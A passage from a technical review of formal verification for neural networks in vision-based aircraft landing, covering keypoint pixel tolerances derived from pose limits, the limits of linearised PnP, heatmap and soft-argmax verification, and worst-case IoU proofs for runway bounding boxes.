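The two-error example assumes that the corners have no vertical error, but vertical errors matter because they affect the estimated roll. Rolling the camera by 1 degree shifts the near corners sideways by 3.6 pixels and the far corners by 0.9, and moving the camera 1.2 m sideways produces the same shifts. PnP can distinguish roll from sideways movement only by the tilt of the runway's edges. With 1 degree of roll, one end of the near edge rises by 1.2 pixels and the other end drops by the same amount.

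If the network places one near corner a pixel too low and the other a pixel too high, PnP returns a false roll of 0.8 degrees and a false lateral offset of 0.95 m. Shifting both near corners sideways by a pixel causes a false lateral offset of only 0.44 m.

With all eight coordinates free to vary, and only the lateral and heading limits in force, the best box has these tolerances:

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
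|---|---|---|
| Near corners | 1.1 pixels | 0.5 pixels |
| Far corners | 1.1 pixels | 2.1 pixels |

Each coordinate again gets an equal share of the 2 m, now an eighth, which halves the horizontal tolerances. Limits on height and distance would shrink the box further. The vertical tolerance at the near corners is already no larger than the mean corner error of the best soft-argmax networks that Valentin and colleagues tested.

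The polytope, by contrast, is unbounded in two directions, because the eight keypoint coordinates determine only six pose parameters. For example, tilting the near edge by 1 pixel at each end and the far edge by 4 pixels the other way does not change the pose in the linear map. But it leaves a large reprojection error after PnP, which a consistency check could detect.

If another instrument supplies the attitude, roll and heading no longer have to be estimated along with lateral position. The 2 m tolerance then allows an error of about 5 pixels in every horizontal coordinate. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* reports a similar gain in its simulation of a 50 m wide runway, where supplying the attitude made the position bounds about ten times tighter. The paper attributes the difference to how weakly four corners determine roll and heading.

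That calculation treats the supplied attitude as exact. On the illustrative runway, a 0.1-degree error in the supplied heading shifts the estimated position by 2 m, which uses up the whole lateral tolerance. Supplying the attitude therefore replaces a demanding requirement on the network with one on the heading instrument.

### The sampling test on a parked airliner

Luo and colleagues tested their allocation on their parked airliner, not on a runway. The dataset has 7,320 overhead images of 1,920 × 1,200 pixels, and the 23 keypoints give 46 coordinates. The pose thresholds were 10 degrees about each axis and 4, 4 and 20 metres for the three position components. The unit of metres comes from *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026), which uses the same data. A factor α scales all the thresholds together.

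The first test checked whether errors inside the box give an acceptable pose. For each of 3,000 images, Luo and colleagues drew 5,000 random vertices of the box, where every coordinate is at its upper or lower limit. They added these errors to the true keypoints and solved PnP. With α and κ both at 1.0, 99.8978% of the 15 million samples gave an acceptable pose.

The second test sampled acceptable pose errors at random, projected the keypoints from each wrong pose, and checked whether all 46 coordinate errors fell inside the box. They did for only 3.07 in 100,000 pose errors. The box therefore excludes nearly every pose error the designer is willing to accept.

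The number of dimensions explains most of this. A pose has six components, so if the box reached 18% of the way to the limit in each of six independent directions, it would contain 0.18⁶, or about 3 in 100,000, of the acceptable pose errors. On the illustrative runway, the same kind of loss occurred in only two directions, and the box contained 2% of the acceptable errors. Adding keypoints also makes the test harder to pass, because a single coordinate outside its tolerance puts the whole pose error outside the box.

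The effect of the safety factor fits this explanation. Raising κ to 1.5 should shrink a six-dimensional volume by a factor of 1.5⁶, or about 11. The measured share fell by a factor of 31, to one in a million, and rounding the tolerances down to whole pixels probably accounts for the rest. Rounding would also explain why halving the pose thresholds cut the share to 2 in a million. In an exactly linear problem with fractional tolerances, the box and the set of acceptable poses would shrink in proportion, and the share would not change.

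Luo and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to treating the keypoints as independent. Luo and Liu dropped that assumption and checked the joint polytope directly, which let them prove robustness at pose thresholds where the box method proved none. Their proof covers only the keypoint errors. They still derive the polytope from the linear map, so the step from keypoints to pose remains an approximation.

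### Why sampled vertices do not bound the worst case

A box in 46 dimensions has 2⁴⁶ vertices, about 70 trillion, and the test used only 5,000 of them per image. Random vertices are also easy tests. The worst vertex for a given pose component is the one where all 46 errors push that component the same way, whereas at a random vertex the errors push in both directions and largely cancel. If every coordinate contributes equally, the typical error in that component is 1/√46 of the worst case, or about 15%.

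A box can pass at 99.9% of random vertices even if its worst vertex causes twice the permitted error in one pose component. In such a box, a random vertex breaks the limit only if at least 35 of the 46 errors shift that component in the same direction. The chance of that is about 1 in 1,900, so about 99.95% of random vertices pass.

The failures are more informative than the passes. A share of 0.998978 means that about 15,000 samples broke the pose limits. If PnP were exactly linear, the allocation would guarantee that every vertex stayed within those limits, so each failure is a counterexample to linearity. The linear map was probably badly wrong in those cases, because random vertices should produce only a fraction of the permitted error.

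About 100 samples failed with κ at 1.5. No samples failed with κ at 2.0, but the box then contained none of the sampled acceptable pose errors.

Luo and colleagues conclude that a successful verification implies robustness "with high probability". That probability is for vertices drawn at random, but a network's errors are not random draws. For example, glare on one side of the image could push many keypoints in the same direction on every frame.

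### Where the linear map fails

The implicit function theorem guarantees a smooth map from keypoints to pose only in some neighbourhood of the starting point, and does not give that neighbourhood's size. How far from that point the linear map stays accurate depends on the geometry.

The linear map is less accurate at long range. If the network makes the near edge of the illustrative runway 4 pixels too narrow at 1,000 m, the linear map gives a distance error of 29.6 m and the width formula gives 30.5 m. At 3,000 m, where the edge is only 45 pixels wide, the same mistake gives 267 m with the linear map and 293 m with the width formula. The linear map understates the error when the edge looks too narrow and overstates it when the edge looks too wide, so a symmetric tolerance based on it is unsafe when the edge looks too narrow.

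PnP is also more sensitive to image errors at low height. According to Valentin and colleagues, standard solvers usually succeed at approach angles of at least 1 degree, which on the illustrative approach corresponds to a height of 23 m at 1,000 m from the threshold. For a camera with known height and pitch, a one-row error at the near edge shifts the estimated distance by 4.9 m at a height of 68 m, but by 15 m at 23 m. Close to the ground, the linear map can return a negative height. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* avoids this by using the logarithms of height and distance in its solver, so both stay positive.

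The third difficulty is that all four corners lie in nearly the same plane. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* lists coplanar keypoints among the arrangements where PnP can become ill-conditioned, meaning that tiny input errors cause large output errors. Coplanar points can still give a usable pose. Hiba, Gáti and Manecy (2021), in *Optical Navigation Sensor for Runway Relative Positioning of Aircraft during Final Approach*, compute the pose from the white threshold bars because the bars share a plane, which makes the calculation a homography. But when a flat target is so far away that perspective hardly changes its shape, two different orientations can fit the corners almost equally well, and a small error can make PnP jump from one to the other. A linear map cannot represent this jump because it describes only small changes in one solution.

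Hiba and colleagues also point out that runways a kilometre or more long are not flat, and that many have a bump in the middle. If the far end of the illustrative runway were 10 m higher than the near end and the software assumed a flat runway, the far corners would appear 7.5 pixels too high. PnP would then overestimate the aircraft's height by 3.3 m, even if the network made no errors.

Valentin and colleagues compared the linear map with two other methods. One solved PnP again for each of many simulated noise samples, and the other drew poses by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard way of sampling from a probability distribution. The linear map was about a hundred times faster and often just as accurate, but in some cases it produced overconfident estimates. These results support using it for typical errors, but a robustness specification concerns the largest errors.

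### Bounding what the linear map leaves out

The true pose error is the linear prediction plus a remainder:

δq = M δy + ρ(δy)

If the remainder in each pose component is at most ρ_max for every error in the box, and ε is the list of pose limits, then the box is safe when

|M| δ + ρ_max ≤ ε

For a function of one variable, the remainder is at most half the largest second derivative on the interval, times the square of the error.

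For example, suppose the distance is calculated from the near edge and the along-track error at 1,000 m may be at most 30 m. The linear map alone gives a width tolerance of 30/7.41 = 4.05 pixels, but an edge measured 4.05 pixels too narrow gives an error of 30.9 m. The second derivative of the distance f W/w, where w is the width in pixels, is 2 f W/w³, which is at most 0.12 m per square pixel for width errors of up to 4 pixels. The remainder is then at most ½ × 0.12 × 4² = 0.96 m, which leaves 29.04 m for the linear part, or 3.9 pixels. This tolerance is proved to keep the error within 30 m, and it is only 3% smaller than the one from the linear map alone.

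A safety factor κ of 1.5 reserves a third of each pose limit for the remainder, or 0.67 m of the 2 m limit. Showing that the remainder stays below 0.67 m throughout the box would prove the claim. Without that step, κ is a guess, because sampling can show that it is too small but not that it is large enough.

For the full PnP calculation, a program would have to bound the second derivatives over the eight-dimensional box, probably by dividing the box into small pieces. M also changes with the pose, so the bound has to hold for every pose the specification covers. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* shows that PnP has a finite Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast its output can change, as long as the keypoints stay clear of degenerate arrangements. The paper does not give the constant's value, which is needed for a repair.

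*Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation* (Shaikewitz, Georgiou and Carlone, 2025) bounds the pose without linearisation. It starts from measured keypoints, each known to lie within r pixels of the truth horizontally and vertically. A pose is possible only if its projected keypoints lie within those limits of the measured ones. Projection divides by depth, so multiplying both sides of each limit by the depth gives inequalities that are linear in the position and the entries of the rotation matrix. A convex optimisation then finds an ellipsoid that contains every possible pose.

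The ellipsoid can be long in one direction and narrow in the others, which suits a runway. For the illustrative runway, with a tolerance of 1 pixel on every coordinate, the linear map gives worst-case errors of about 16 m along the track but only 2 m across it. A spherical bound would have to allow 16 m in both directions.

This method bounds the pose for one set of measured keypoints, but a specification has to cover every set the network might produce. If each of the eight corner coordinates is within r pixels of its true value, the measured corners differ from the true corners by at most √8 r, as a root sum of squares. If PnP finds the best fit, the pose it returns fits the measured corners at least as well as the true pose does, so its corners are within 2√8 r, or about 5.7r, of the true corners by the same measure. An ellipsoid around all poses that meet this wider limit therefore bounds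 the PnP error for every set of keypoints within the r-pixel tolerance.

These bounds are loose. On the illustrative runway, a tolerance of 1 pixel would give a lateral bound of roughly 11 m or more, compared with 2.1 m from the linear map. The bounds can also become uninformative when the keypoint regions are large. In *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* (2023), one object had regions ten times larger than those of the other objects because of inconsistent labels, and its worst-case rotation error was mostly 180 degrees, which excludes no orientation. For tolerances of a pixel or two at 1,000 m, bounding the remainder of the linear map should give a much tighter result.

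## Writing and proving keypoint properties

A pixel tolerance has to be written as a formula that a verifier accepts, and the right formula depends on how the network represents a keypoint. Some networks output coordinates directly. Others output a heatmap for each keypoint, and the keypoint's position is either the pixel with the highest value or a weighted average of all pixel positions.

### Coordinates as direct outputs

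The detector in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* outputs the coordinates of the four runway corners itself. Write f_k(x) for coordinate k, r_k for its reference and T_k for its tolerance. Each coordinate then needs two linear inequalities, which must hold for every x in X:

f_k(x) ≥ r_k − T_k

f_k(x) ≤ r_k + T_k

Four corners give 16 inequalities, and an image that violates any of them is a counterexample. Existing verifiers accept properties in this form. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a yearly contest in which several problems require a predicted number to stay within an interval. One of these problems, from Collins Aerospace, concerns the remaining life of mechanical parts.

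A joint tolerance is no harder to state for such a network, because each face of the keypoint polytope is also a linear inequality on the outputs. On the illustrative runway, a lateral tolerance of 2 m allows the shift a of the near corners and the shift b of the far corners to differ by at most 4.5 pixels. Suppose a brightness change t between −1 and 1 moves all four predicted corners 10t pixels to the right. Every corner can then exceed its independent tolerance of 2.25 pixels, but a − b is always 0. A verifier that expresses both shifts in terms of t proves the joint limit, while one that tracks only the range of each shift bounds a − b between −20 and 20, which is too loose to prove it.

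The contest's file format cannot express a limit that depends on both the input and the output. One problem, about a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, works around this with an added connection that copies the input to the output and a linear layer that compares the two. The same method would suit corner positions that move with the camera.

A detector that outputs several candidates needs further conditions, because only the highest-scoring candidate's coordinates reach PnP. The simplest condition is that the same candidate always scores highest, which *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* assumes in its theoretical analysis. This is too strict when two candidates mark the same runway, since a swap between them does no harm. A looser condition is that whichever candidate scores highest has its corners within tolerance, but this gives the verifier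 more cases to check.

### A heatmap peak that must not move

In a heatmap, the predicted position is the index of the highest pixel, and the distance this peak has moved is not a linear function of the scores. The simplest property forbids any movement. Write z_i,p(x) for the score of pixel p in heatmap i, and pᵢ for the highest pixel of that heatmap on the unperturbed image. The property is

z_i,pᵢ(x) > z_i,p(x) for every x in X, every keypoint i and every other pixel p.

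This property applies the classifier property to each keypoint, treating pixels as the classes. It needs no assumption about the heatmap's shape. It uses the network's own output on the clean input as the reference, so it expresses stability, not accuracy.

In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023) checked this property on a landing network from Boeing. The network is a U-Net, which outputs a score for every pixel, and has about 2 million parameters. It finds 16 keypoints: the four runway corners, four points on the threshold marking and eight on the touchdown markings. Software first reduces the camera image from 4,000 × 3,096 pixels to 112 × 112 in greyscale. The property therefore compares each peak with 12,543 other pixels, which makes about 200,000 comparisons for all 16 keypoints.

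They extended VENUS, a complete verifier, to handle this network, and ran it on 20 random images with a limit of three hours.

| Change | Largest size | Proved | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| White noise | 10⁻⁸ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
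| White noise | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

The white-noise proofs cover only pixel changes far smaller than one grey level. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one grey level is about 0.004, or 400,000 times the proved bound of 10⁻⁸. Each pixel of the reduced image covers about 1,000 camera pixels. Even if its value is the average of theirs, changing one camera pixel by one grey level changes it by about 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is 400 times the bound.

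The brightness proofs are more useful, since a change of 0.05 is about 13 grey levels. Robustness to brightness changes is easier to verify because a brightness change, like a blend of two images, has only one degree of freedom. Confining the noise to small neighbourhoods of the keypoints also helped. With neighbourhoods of size 2, the network was robust to noise of 0.01 on every image, but with size 64 it was robust on none.

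Even a proof for realistic noise would do little to show that a 2 m tolerance is met, because the heatmap is coarse, with each pixel spanning about 36 by 28 camera pixels. The near edge of the illustrative runway would be less than four heatmap pixels wide, and the far edge less than one. Even the center of the correct heatmap pixel can be 18 camera pixels from the true corner horizontally. If both near peaks moved sideways by one heatmap pixel and the far peaks stayed in place, the lateral error would be 36/2.25 = 16 m.

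The coarse grid can also produce counterexamples of little interest. When a corner lies close to the border between two heatmap pixels, their scores are probably almost equal, and a tiny change can move the peak from one to the other. This small shift breaks the property just as a jump to the other end of the runway would, although the two are different kinds of failure. Kouvaros and colleagues do not report how far the peaks moved.

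### Pooled pixels as classes

To allow some movement, Luo and colleagues divide each heatmap into rectangular cells, average the scores in each cell, and treat the cells as classes. For a tolerance of δ pixels, a cell is 2δ + 1 pixels wide, and padding at the edge of the heatmap centres one cell on the true keypoint. The property is that this cell P* has the highest average:

mean of z over P* > mean of z over P, for every x in X and every other cell P.

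Averaging is linear, so an ordinary verifier for classifiers can handle the result. It also reduces the number of classes. With a tolerance of 2 pixels, a 64 × 64 heatmap has about 170 classes, one per cell, instead of 4,096, one per pixel. The tolerances come from the box inside the keypoint polytope, so each keypoint has its own cell size.

The network used in flight does not have these cells. It takes either the highest pixel or an average position over the whole heatmap, while the verifier checks a substitute network that ends in pooling. Luo and colleagues prove that the two networks agree if each heatmap, after its scores are converted to weights, has a single peak and is symmetric about the horizontal and vertical lines through it. The cell centred closest to the peak then has the highest average, so P* scores highest exactly when the peak is within the tolerance. Symmetry also makes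 the average position coincide with the peak.

Without this assumption, a proof can be wrong. For example, suppose a row of nine pixels has its true keypoint at column 5 and the tolerance is 1, so that each cell is three pixels wide. If the scores are 0, 0, 0, then 5, 5, 5, then 0, 9, 0, the middle cell averages 5 and the right cell averages 3. The property therefore holds, but the highest pixel is at column 8. Soft argmax would give 7.8, which is also outside the tolerance. The property can also fail when the peak is correct, as it does if the middle cell's scores are 0, 9, 0 and the right cell's are 4, 4, 4.

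Heatmaps for runway images are likely to have second peaks, because the corners of a parallel runway look much like the correct ones. Luo and colleagues tested the assumption on 3,000 clean and 4,000 altered images of their parked airliner. They measured the heatmaps' skew and spread and the distance of the mean from the median and the peak, and all were small. But a proof needs the assumption to hold for every image in the input set, including unsampled ones. They also ran this test on the larger of their two networks, while most of their verification results are for the smaller one. Their proof therefore covers the pooled substitute, and the evidence that it extends to the real network is statistical.

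The smaller network has about 657,000 parameters and takes 64 × 64 images. Its verification covered all blends of images with vehicles, people and other objects pasted in. The table gives the verified rate and the mean time per image. The full pose limits are the same as in the earlier sampling test.

| Objects pasted in | Full limits | Limits 1.5 times as wide | Full limits, safety factor κ of 1.5 |
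|---|---|---|---|
| 2, beside the aircraft | 55.0%, 38 s | 88.5%, 12 s | 16.9%, 82 s |
| 4, beside the aircraft | 55.3%, 73 s | 85.5%, 23 s | 16.7%, 128 s |
| 2, over the aircraft | 42.2%, 82 s | 74.1%, 31 s | 13.1%, 133 s |
| 4, over the aircraft | 28.0%, 109 s | 50.4%, 60 s | 10.6%, 184 s |

The last column shows the price of the safety factor, which costs more than three fifths of the proofs in every row.

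The method scales to a network of realistic size. On a ResNet-18 with about 12 million parameters and 256 × 256 images, the verifier proved about 94% of cases at the wider limits, though under a milder disturbance, a 3 × 3 square of random pixels. Proofs took about 5 minutes on average when the squares were away from the aircraft and 26 minutes when they were over keypoints.

### A joint tolerance on all keypoints

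Luo and Liu's network takes each keypoint from the highest-valued pixel instead of pooling. Their property is that the errors of all keypoints together lie in the polytope derived from the pose limits, rather than within independent tolerances.

A verifier first computes a reachable set of heatmaps:

Z = C + α₁G₁ + … + αₘGₘ, with every α between −1 and 1

Here C holds the central scores of all the heatmaps, and each G describes how one source of variation changes them together. A second program searches this reachable set for a failure. It chooses the values of α, one pixel in each heatmap, and at least one face of the polytope that the resulting errors must violate. Each chosen pixel must score at least as high as every pixel that the polytope would permit for that keypoint. The conditions are linear and the choices of pixel and face are binary variables, so this is a mixed-integer linear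 program. If it has no solution, no heatmap in the reachable set breaks the tolerance, and the property is proved.

An invented example with two 3 × 3 heatmaps shows the advantage. Both true keypoints are at the centre, and a single number α between −1 and 1 describes the change in the image. All pixels outside the middle rows score −5, and the middle rows are:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
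| Heatmap 1 | 0.5 − α | 1 | 0.5 + α |
| Heatmap 2 | 0.4 − α | 1 | 0.4 + α |

Suppose the property requires the two horizontal errors to differ by at most 1 pixel, a limit of the same form as the one on a − b. It fails only if the first peak moves right and the second left, or the reverse. The first case needs 0.5 + α ≥ 1 and 0.4 − α ≥ 1, so α would have to be at least 0.5 and at most −0.6. The reverse needs α to be at most −0.5 and at least 0.6. Neither is possible, so the program has no solution and the property holds.

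Independent tolerances fail on the same heatmaps. They can allow one keypoint to move 1 pixel and the other not at all, but at α = 0.8 both peaks move right. In their own 3 × 3 example, Luo and Liu limit the sum of four coordinate errors to between −1 and 1. Of the 81 possible pairs of positions, 30 satisfy this limit, but only 3 satisfy the independent tolerances.

A solution to the program does not prove that the network fails. Suppose the verifier had not kept track of the dependence between the two heatmaps and had described the second with its own number β. The program would then have the solution α = 1 and β = −1, which moves the peaks apart, although the network never produces those heatmaps together. The correct answer in that case is "unknown".

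Without simplification, the program would need 94,208 binary variables for the pixels alone, one for each pixel in 23 heatmaps of 64 × 64. Luo and Liu remove any pixel whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of some permitted pixel, because such a pixel can never be the peak. This left about 50 binary variables on average with four objects beside the aircraft. With four objects over the aircraft, roughly 800 to 2,000 remained because the scores varied more.

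### What the 2026 comparison found

Luo and Liu ran both methods on the smaller airliner network. These are the results with one object pasted beside the aircraft. Of the 200 images, only those on which the network's clean output already met the joint tolerance were eligible.

| Pose limits | Eligible images | Passed sampling | Proved, joint tolerance | Proved, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 200 | 100% | 99.5% | 47.5% |
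| Half | 198 | 100% | 99.0% | 0% |
| A fifth | 190 | 100% | 71.6% | 0% |
| A tenth | 97 | 88.7% | 10.3% | 0% |

The pooling method's low rates probably come more from its tolerances than from its verifier. At the full limits, it proved the property for 55.5% of images under contrast changes of up to 0.05%, and for 54.0% under changes twenty times larger. If the contrast changes caused the failures, the smaller ones should have produced far more proofs. More likely, many clean outputs already lay outside the independent tolerances while satisfying the joint one. The 64 × 64 heatmap makes this worse because each of its pixels covers about 30 by 19 camera pixels, and a tolerance smaller than one heatmap pixel rounds down to zero.

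At a tenth of the limits, the gap between 10.3% and 88.7% probably has a different cause, which is that the joint method failed to prove many images that are robust. It proved 10 of the 97 eligible images, sampling found a real failure for 11, and the other 76 remain undecided. With one altered picture, the input set is just the line of blends between it and the original. A hundred random samples cover that line quite densely, so most of the 76 are probably robust.

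Luo and Liu blame the reachable set, which contains heatmaps the network cannot produce. When limits are tight, a small excess is enough to include a forbidden combination. This is surely part of the explanation, but the contrast results do not fit it well. Reducing the contrast change from 1% to 0.05% should have shrunk the reachable set, yet the share proved rose only from 8.2% to 11.3%, while 94.8% passed sampling. Splitting the input set into smaller pieces, the usual remedy for loose bounds, might therefore help less than expected.

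Images with objects over the aircraft were harder to prove at every tolerance. At the full limits, the joint method proved 95.4% of images with one such object and 51.6% with four, although every image passed sampling. The mean time rose from 40 seconds with one object to 231 with four. With one object beside the aircraft, the mean time fell from 11.8 seconds at the full limits to 9.1 at a tenth of those limits. The program can stop as soon as it finds one forbidden combination, but a proof has to exclude them all, so the shorter time doesn't mean that the proofs were easier.

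Nobody has published this comparison for a runway. Four corners would give a much smaller program than 23 keypoints, but rounding would matter more. In a crop as coarse as Daedalean's, one crop pixel covers 3.2 camera columns, so rounding to the nearest crop pixel can move a corner by up to 1.6 columns. Moving the near corners right and the far corners left by that much would use 3.2 of the 4.5 columns allowed for a 2 m lateral error.

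### Soft-argmax outputs

Soft argmax avoids this rounding, but every pixel of the heatmap then affects the answer. If pixel j lies in column cⱼ and has score hⱼ, the predicted column is

x̂ = Σⱼ cⱼ exp(hⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)

The denominator is always positive, so the upper limit x̂ ≤ r + T is equivalent to

Σⱼ (cⱼ − r − T) exp(hⱼ) ≤ 0

and the lower limit has the same form. This removes the division but leaves the exponentials, which a verifier built for ReLUs cannot represent exactly.

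Some verifiers can handle softmax, the step that turns scores into weights. They were developed mainly for transformers, a network type that uses softmax throughout. Kaulen and colleagues list the 2025 contest's winner, α,β-CROWN, as supporting transformers and the third-place tool, PyRAT, as supporting softmax. The contest's dedicated transformer problems are small, with at most 76,000 parameters and images of 32 × 32 pixels. Landing networks may need softmax both inside a transformer and at the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), for example, puts a soft-argmax output on a vision transformer that finds runway keypoints.

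A common approach, used in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), is to replace the exponential and then the reciprocal of the denominator with linear bounds. Each replacement adds some slack. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, instead compute the exact range of a softmax-weighted sum when each score can vary independently within an interval. They wrote the method for transformers, but the formula for x̂ is also a softmax-weighted sum, with the column numbers as coefficients.

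Raising a pixel's score pulls the average towards that pixel's column. The average is therefore furthest right when every pixel to its right has its highest score and every pixel to its left has its lowest. The final average is not known in advance, but the maximum can be found by sorting the pixels by column, trying each dividing point and keeping the largest result. For K pixels, this means checking K + 1 candidates instead of 2ᴷ combinations of extreme scores.

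An invented heatmap of 65 × 65 pixels shows how much the background matters. Let the centre pixel score 12 and all others 0, so that the clean prediction is exactly the centre. If every score can vary independently, the formula gives these worst-case errors:

| Variation of each score | Largest error of the highest pixel | Largest error of soft argmax |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 0 | 0.35 columns |
| ±1 | 0 | 1.2 columns |
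| ±2 | 0 | 6.9 columns |

The highest pixel cannot change until the variation reaches 6. The soft argmax output shifts at much smaller variations because about 2,000 background pixels on one side gain weight together while those on the other side lose it. A proof that the peak stays in place therefore does not apply to a network that uses soft argmax. A network could instead average only over a small window around the highest pixel. With a 9 × 9 window, the worst-case error at ±2 is 0.03 columns, provided the peak is proven to stay in place.

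Rezazadeh and Davoodi also prove that no method can give a tighter bound from the interval for each score alone, without information about how the scores vary together. For example, if a brighter image raises every score by 2, the weights do not change, but separate intervals of ±2 still allow an error of 6.9 columns. Bounding the difference between each score and the peak's score avoids this overestimate, because subtracting the same number from all scores leaves softmax unchanged. Valentin and colleagues' network should suit this approach, because a single linear layer computes its heatmaps and a verifier can directly bound differences between that layer's outputs.

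The published tests of the exact formula use small image classifiers. On a model that tells handwritten zeros from ones, with noise of up to 0.03 per pixel, the formula raised the share of images proved robust from 20.3% to 77.8%. That model applies softmax to 16 image patches, whereas a heatmap has thousands of pixels. The formula would still be fast to compute at that size, but the score intervals computed for a large landing network could be too wide to be useful.

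### Counterexamples, unknowns and timeouts

The contest that Kaulen and colleagues describe awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gives none for a timeout, an error or "unknown", and deducts 150 points for a wrong answer. When verifiers disagree, the organisers run the network on the proposed counterexample to check whether it breaks the property.

Papers often report only the verified rate, which doesn't distinguish false properties from undecided ones. Reporting the two separately gives a range for the share of images on which the property is true.

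| Test | Proved | Real counterexample | Undecided | Share on which the property is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kouvaros and colleagues, noise of 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 0–60% |
| Luo and Liu, a tenth of the limits | 10 | 11 | 76 | 10–89% |

The undecided cases need different remedies. VENUS is complete, so its 12 timeouts could in principle end in a proof or a counterexample with more time. When the joint program returns a forbidden set of heatmaps, running it longer on the same reachable set will not help, and the designer needs either a tighter reachable set or an actual image that breaks the tolerance.

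Failures reported by the pooling method are even harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues state that no definite conclusion can be drawn when their verifier reports a violation. The image it returns may push one keypoint outside its independent tolerance while the pose stays acceptable, or it may violate the pooled property while the original network's peak is correct. Running that image through the original network and PnP shows in seconds whether the violation is real.

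The standard search for real counterexamples follows the gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest. When *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* used this search to find the camera roll and contrast with the largest pose error, the search often did worse than random sampling. A better search divided the range of roll and contrast into rectangles and kept only those that could still contain the worst case, which removed over 80% of the range within ten rounds. This pruning relies on the error changing smoothly, so the search could discard a rectangle that contains a sudden switch to another candidate runway.

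## Specifying bounding boxes by overlap and by coverage of the runway

If the crop around the detector's box leaves out a runway corner, a proof about the keypoint network no longer helps, because the network cannot locate a corner outside its input. The box therefore needs its own specification, and the usual starting point is a lower limit on its IoU with the true box.

### Proving a worst-case overlap

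Write b(x) for the predicted box on image x and b* for the true box. The property is

IoU(b(x), b*) ≥ t for every x in X.

Most verifiers handle linear properties, but IoU is not linear in the positions of the box's edges. Cohen and colleagues therefore split the proof into two steps. First, an ordinary verifier computes, for each of the four edges, an interval that contains its position for every image in the set. A second calculation then finds the lowest IoU of any box whose edges lie in those intervals. If that value is at least t, the property holds.

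The simplest version of the second step bounds each area separately. Let A be the area of the true box, P the area of the predicted box and I the area they share. Then

I_min / (A + P_max − I_min) ≤ IoU ≤ I_max / (A + P_min − I_max)

Suppose every edge of the illustrative 135 × 153 pixel box can move 5 pixels either way. The true box has an area of 20,655 pixels, the smallest shared area is 125 × 143 = 17,875, and the largest predicted box is 145 × 163 = 23,635. The lower bound on IoU is then 17,875 / (23,635 + 20,655 − 17,875), or 0.68. No predicted box can have an IoU that low, because the smallest overlap needs all four edges to move inwards and the largest box needs them all to move outwards. The upper bound is 1.16, although an IoU cannot exceed 1.

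(The formula printed in the paper adds the shared area in the denominator instead of subtracting it. With that sign a perfect box would score 1/3 and nothing could ever reach 0.5. It must be a misprint, since some boxes in the published results do pass with this method.)

The exact minimum is almost as easy to compute. When only the left edge moves, IoU peaks at that edge's true position. While the edge is outside the true box, moving it inwards removes area that the boxes do not share, so IoU rises. Once it is inside, moving it further removes shared area, which shrinks proportionally faster than the union, so IoU falls. The lowest IoU on any interval is therefore at one of its two ends. The same is true of the other three edges, so the lowest IoU over all four intervals is at one of the 2⁴ = 16 combinations of end points. The exception is when the intervals are so wide that the left edge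 could pass the right one, or the top edge the bottom one, because the box can then shrink to nothing and the minimum is 0.

In the example, the worst of the 16 combinations has every edge 5 pixels inside the true box, which gives 17,875 / 20,655 = 0.865. For a threshold of 0.5, the exact calculation allows each edge to move about 21 pixels, while the simple one allows only 9.

### The test on runway images

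Cohen and colleagues tried both versions on a small network with three convolutional layers. They used 40 synthetic LARD images of approaches to Reykjavík, taken 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles from the runway and reduced to 256 × 256 pixels. The table gives the share of boxes proved to keep an IoU of at least 0.5.

| Change | Size | Exact minimum | Simple bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.0004 | 97.2% | 25.0% |
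| White noise | 0.0006 | 75.0% | 2.8% |
| White noise | 0.0008 | 27.8% | 0% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 94.4% | 77.8% |
| Brightness | 0.006 | 86.1% | 38.9% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 66.7% | 11.1% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 82.5% | 69.1% |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 38.1% | 13.4% |

The noise and brightness percentages fit a total of 36 images, so 97.2% is probably 35 of them. The second step takes almost no computation compared with the first, so there is no reason to use the simple bounds. But the bounds from the first step have to be tight as well. The results in the table come from CROWN, which tracks how each output depends on the input. When Cohen and colleagues tracked only the range of each quantity, as in the two-number example earlier, they could not verify any of the boxes.

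The perturbations are small. Noise of 0.0004 is a tenth of one grey level, and a brightness change of 0.004 is about one level.

The proofs also failed unevenly along the approach. On one sequence of images, a brightness change of 0.002 left the guaranteed IoU as low as 0.34 when the aircraft was far from the runway. The size of the box explains much of this. The true boxes in the reduced images covered between 70 and 706 pixels. A square box of 706 pixels falls to an IoU of 0.5 when every edge moves inwards by 3.9 pixels, but a square box of 70 pixels does so after only 1.2. (Elsewhere in the paper, all boxes pass at this brightness change, so the image with 0.34 was presumably not among the 36.)

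Cohen and colleagues leave open at what distance the detector should be stable and with what threshold. Their test uses a threshold of 0.5, which is a convention from general object detection. To replace it with a justified figure, a designer has to look at how the next stage uses the box.

### What an overlap of 0.5 permits

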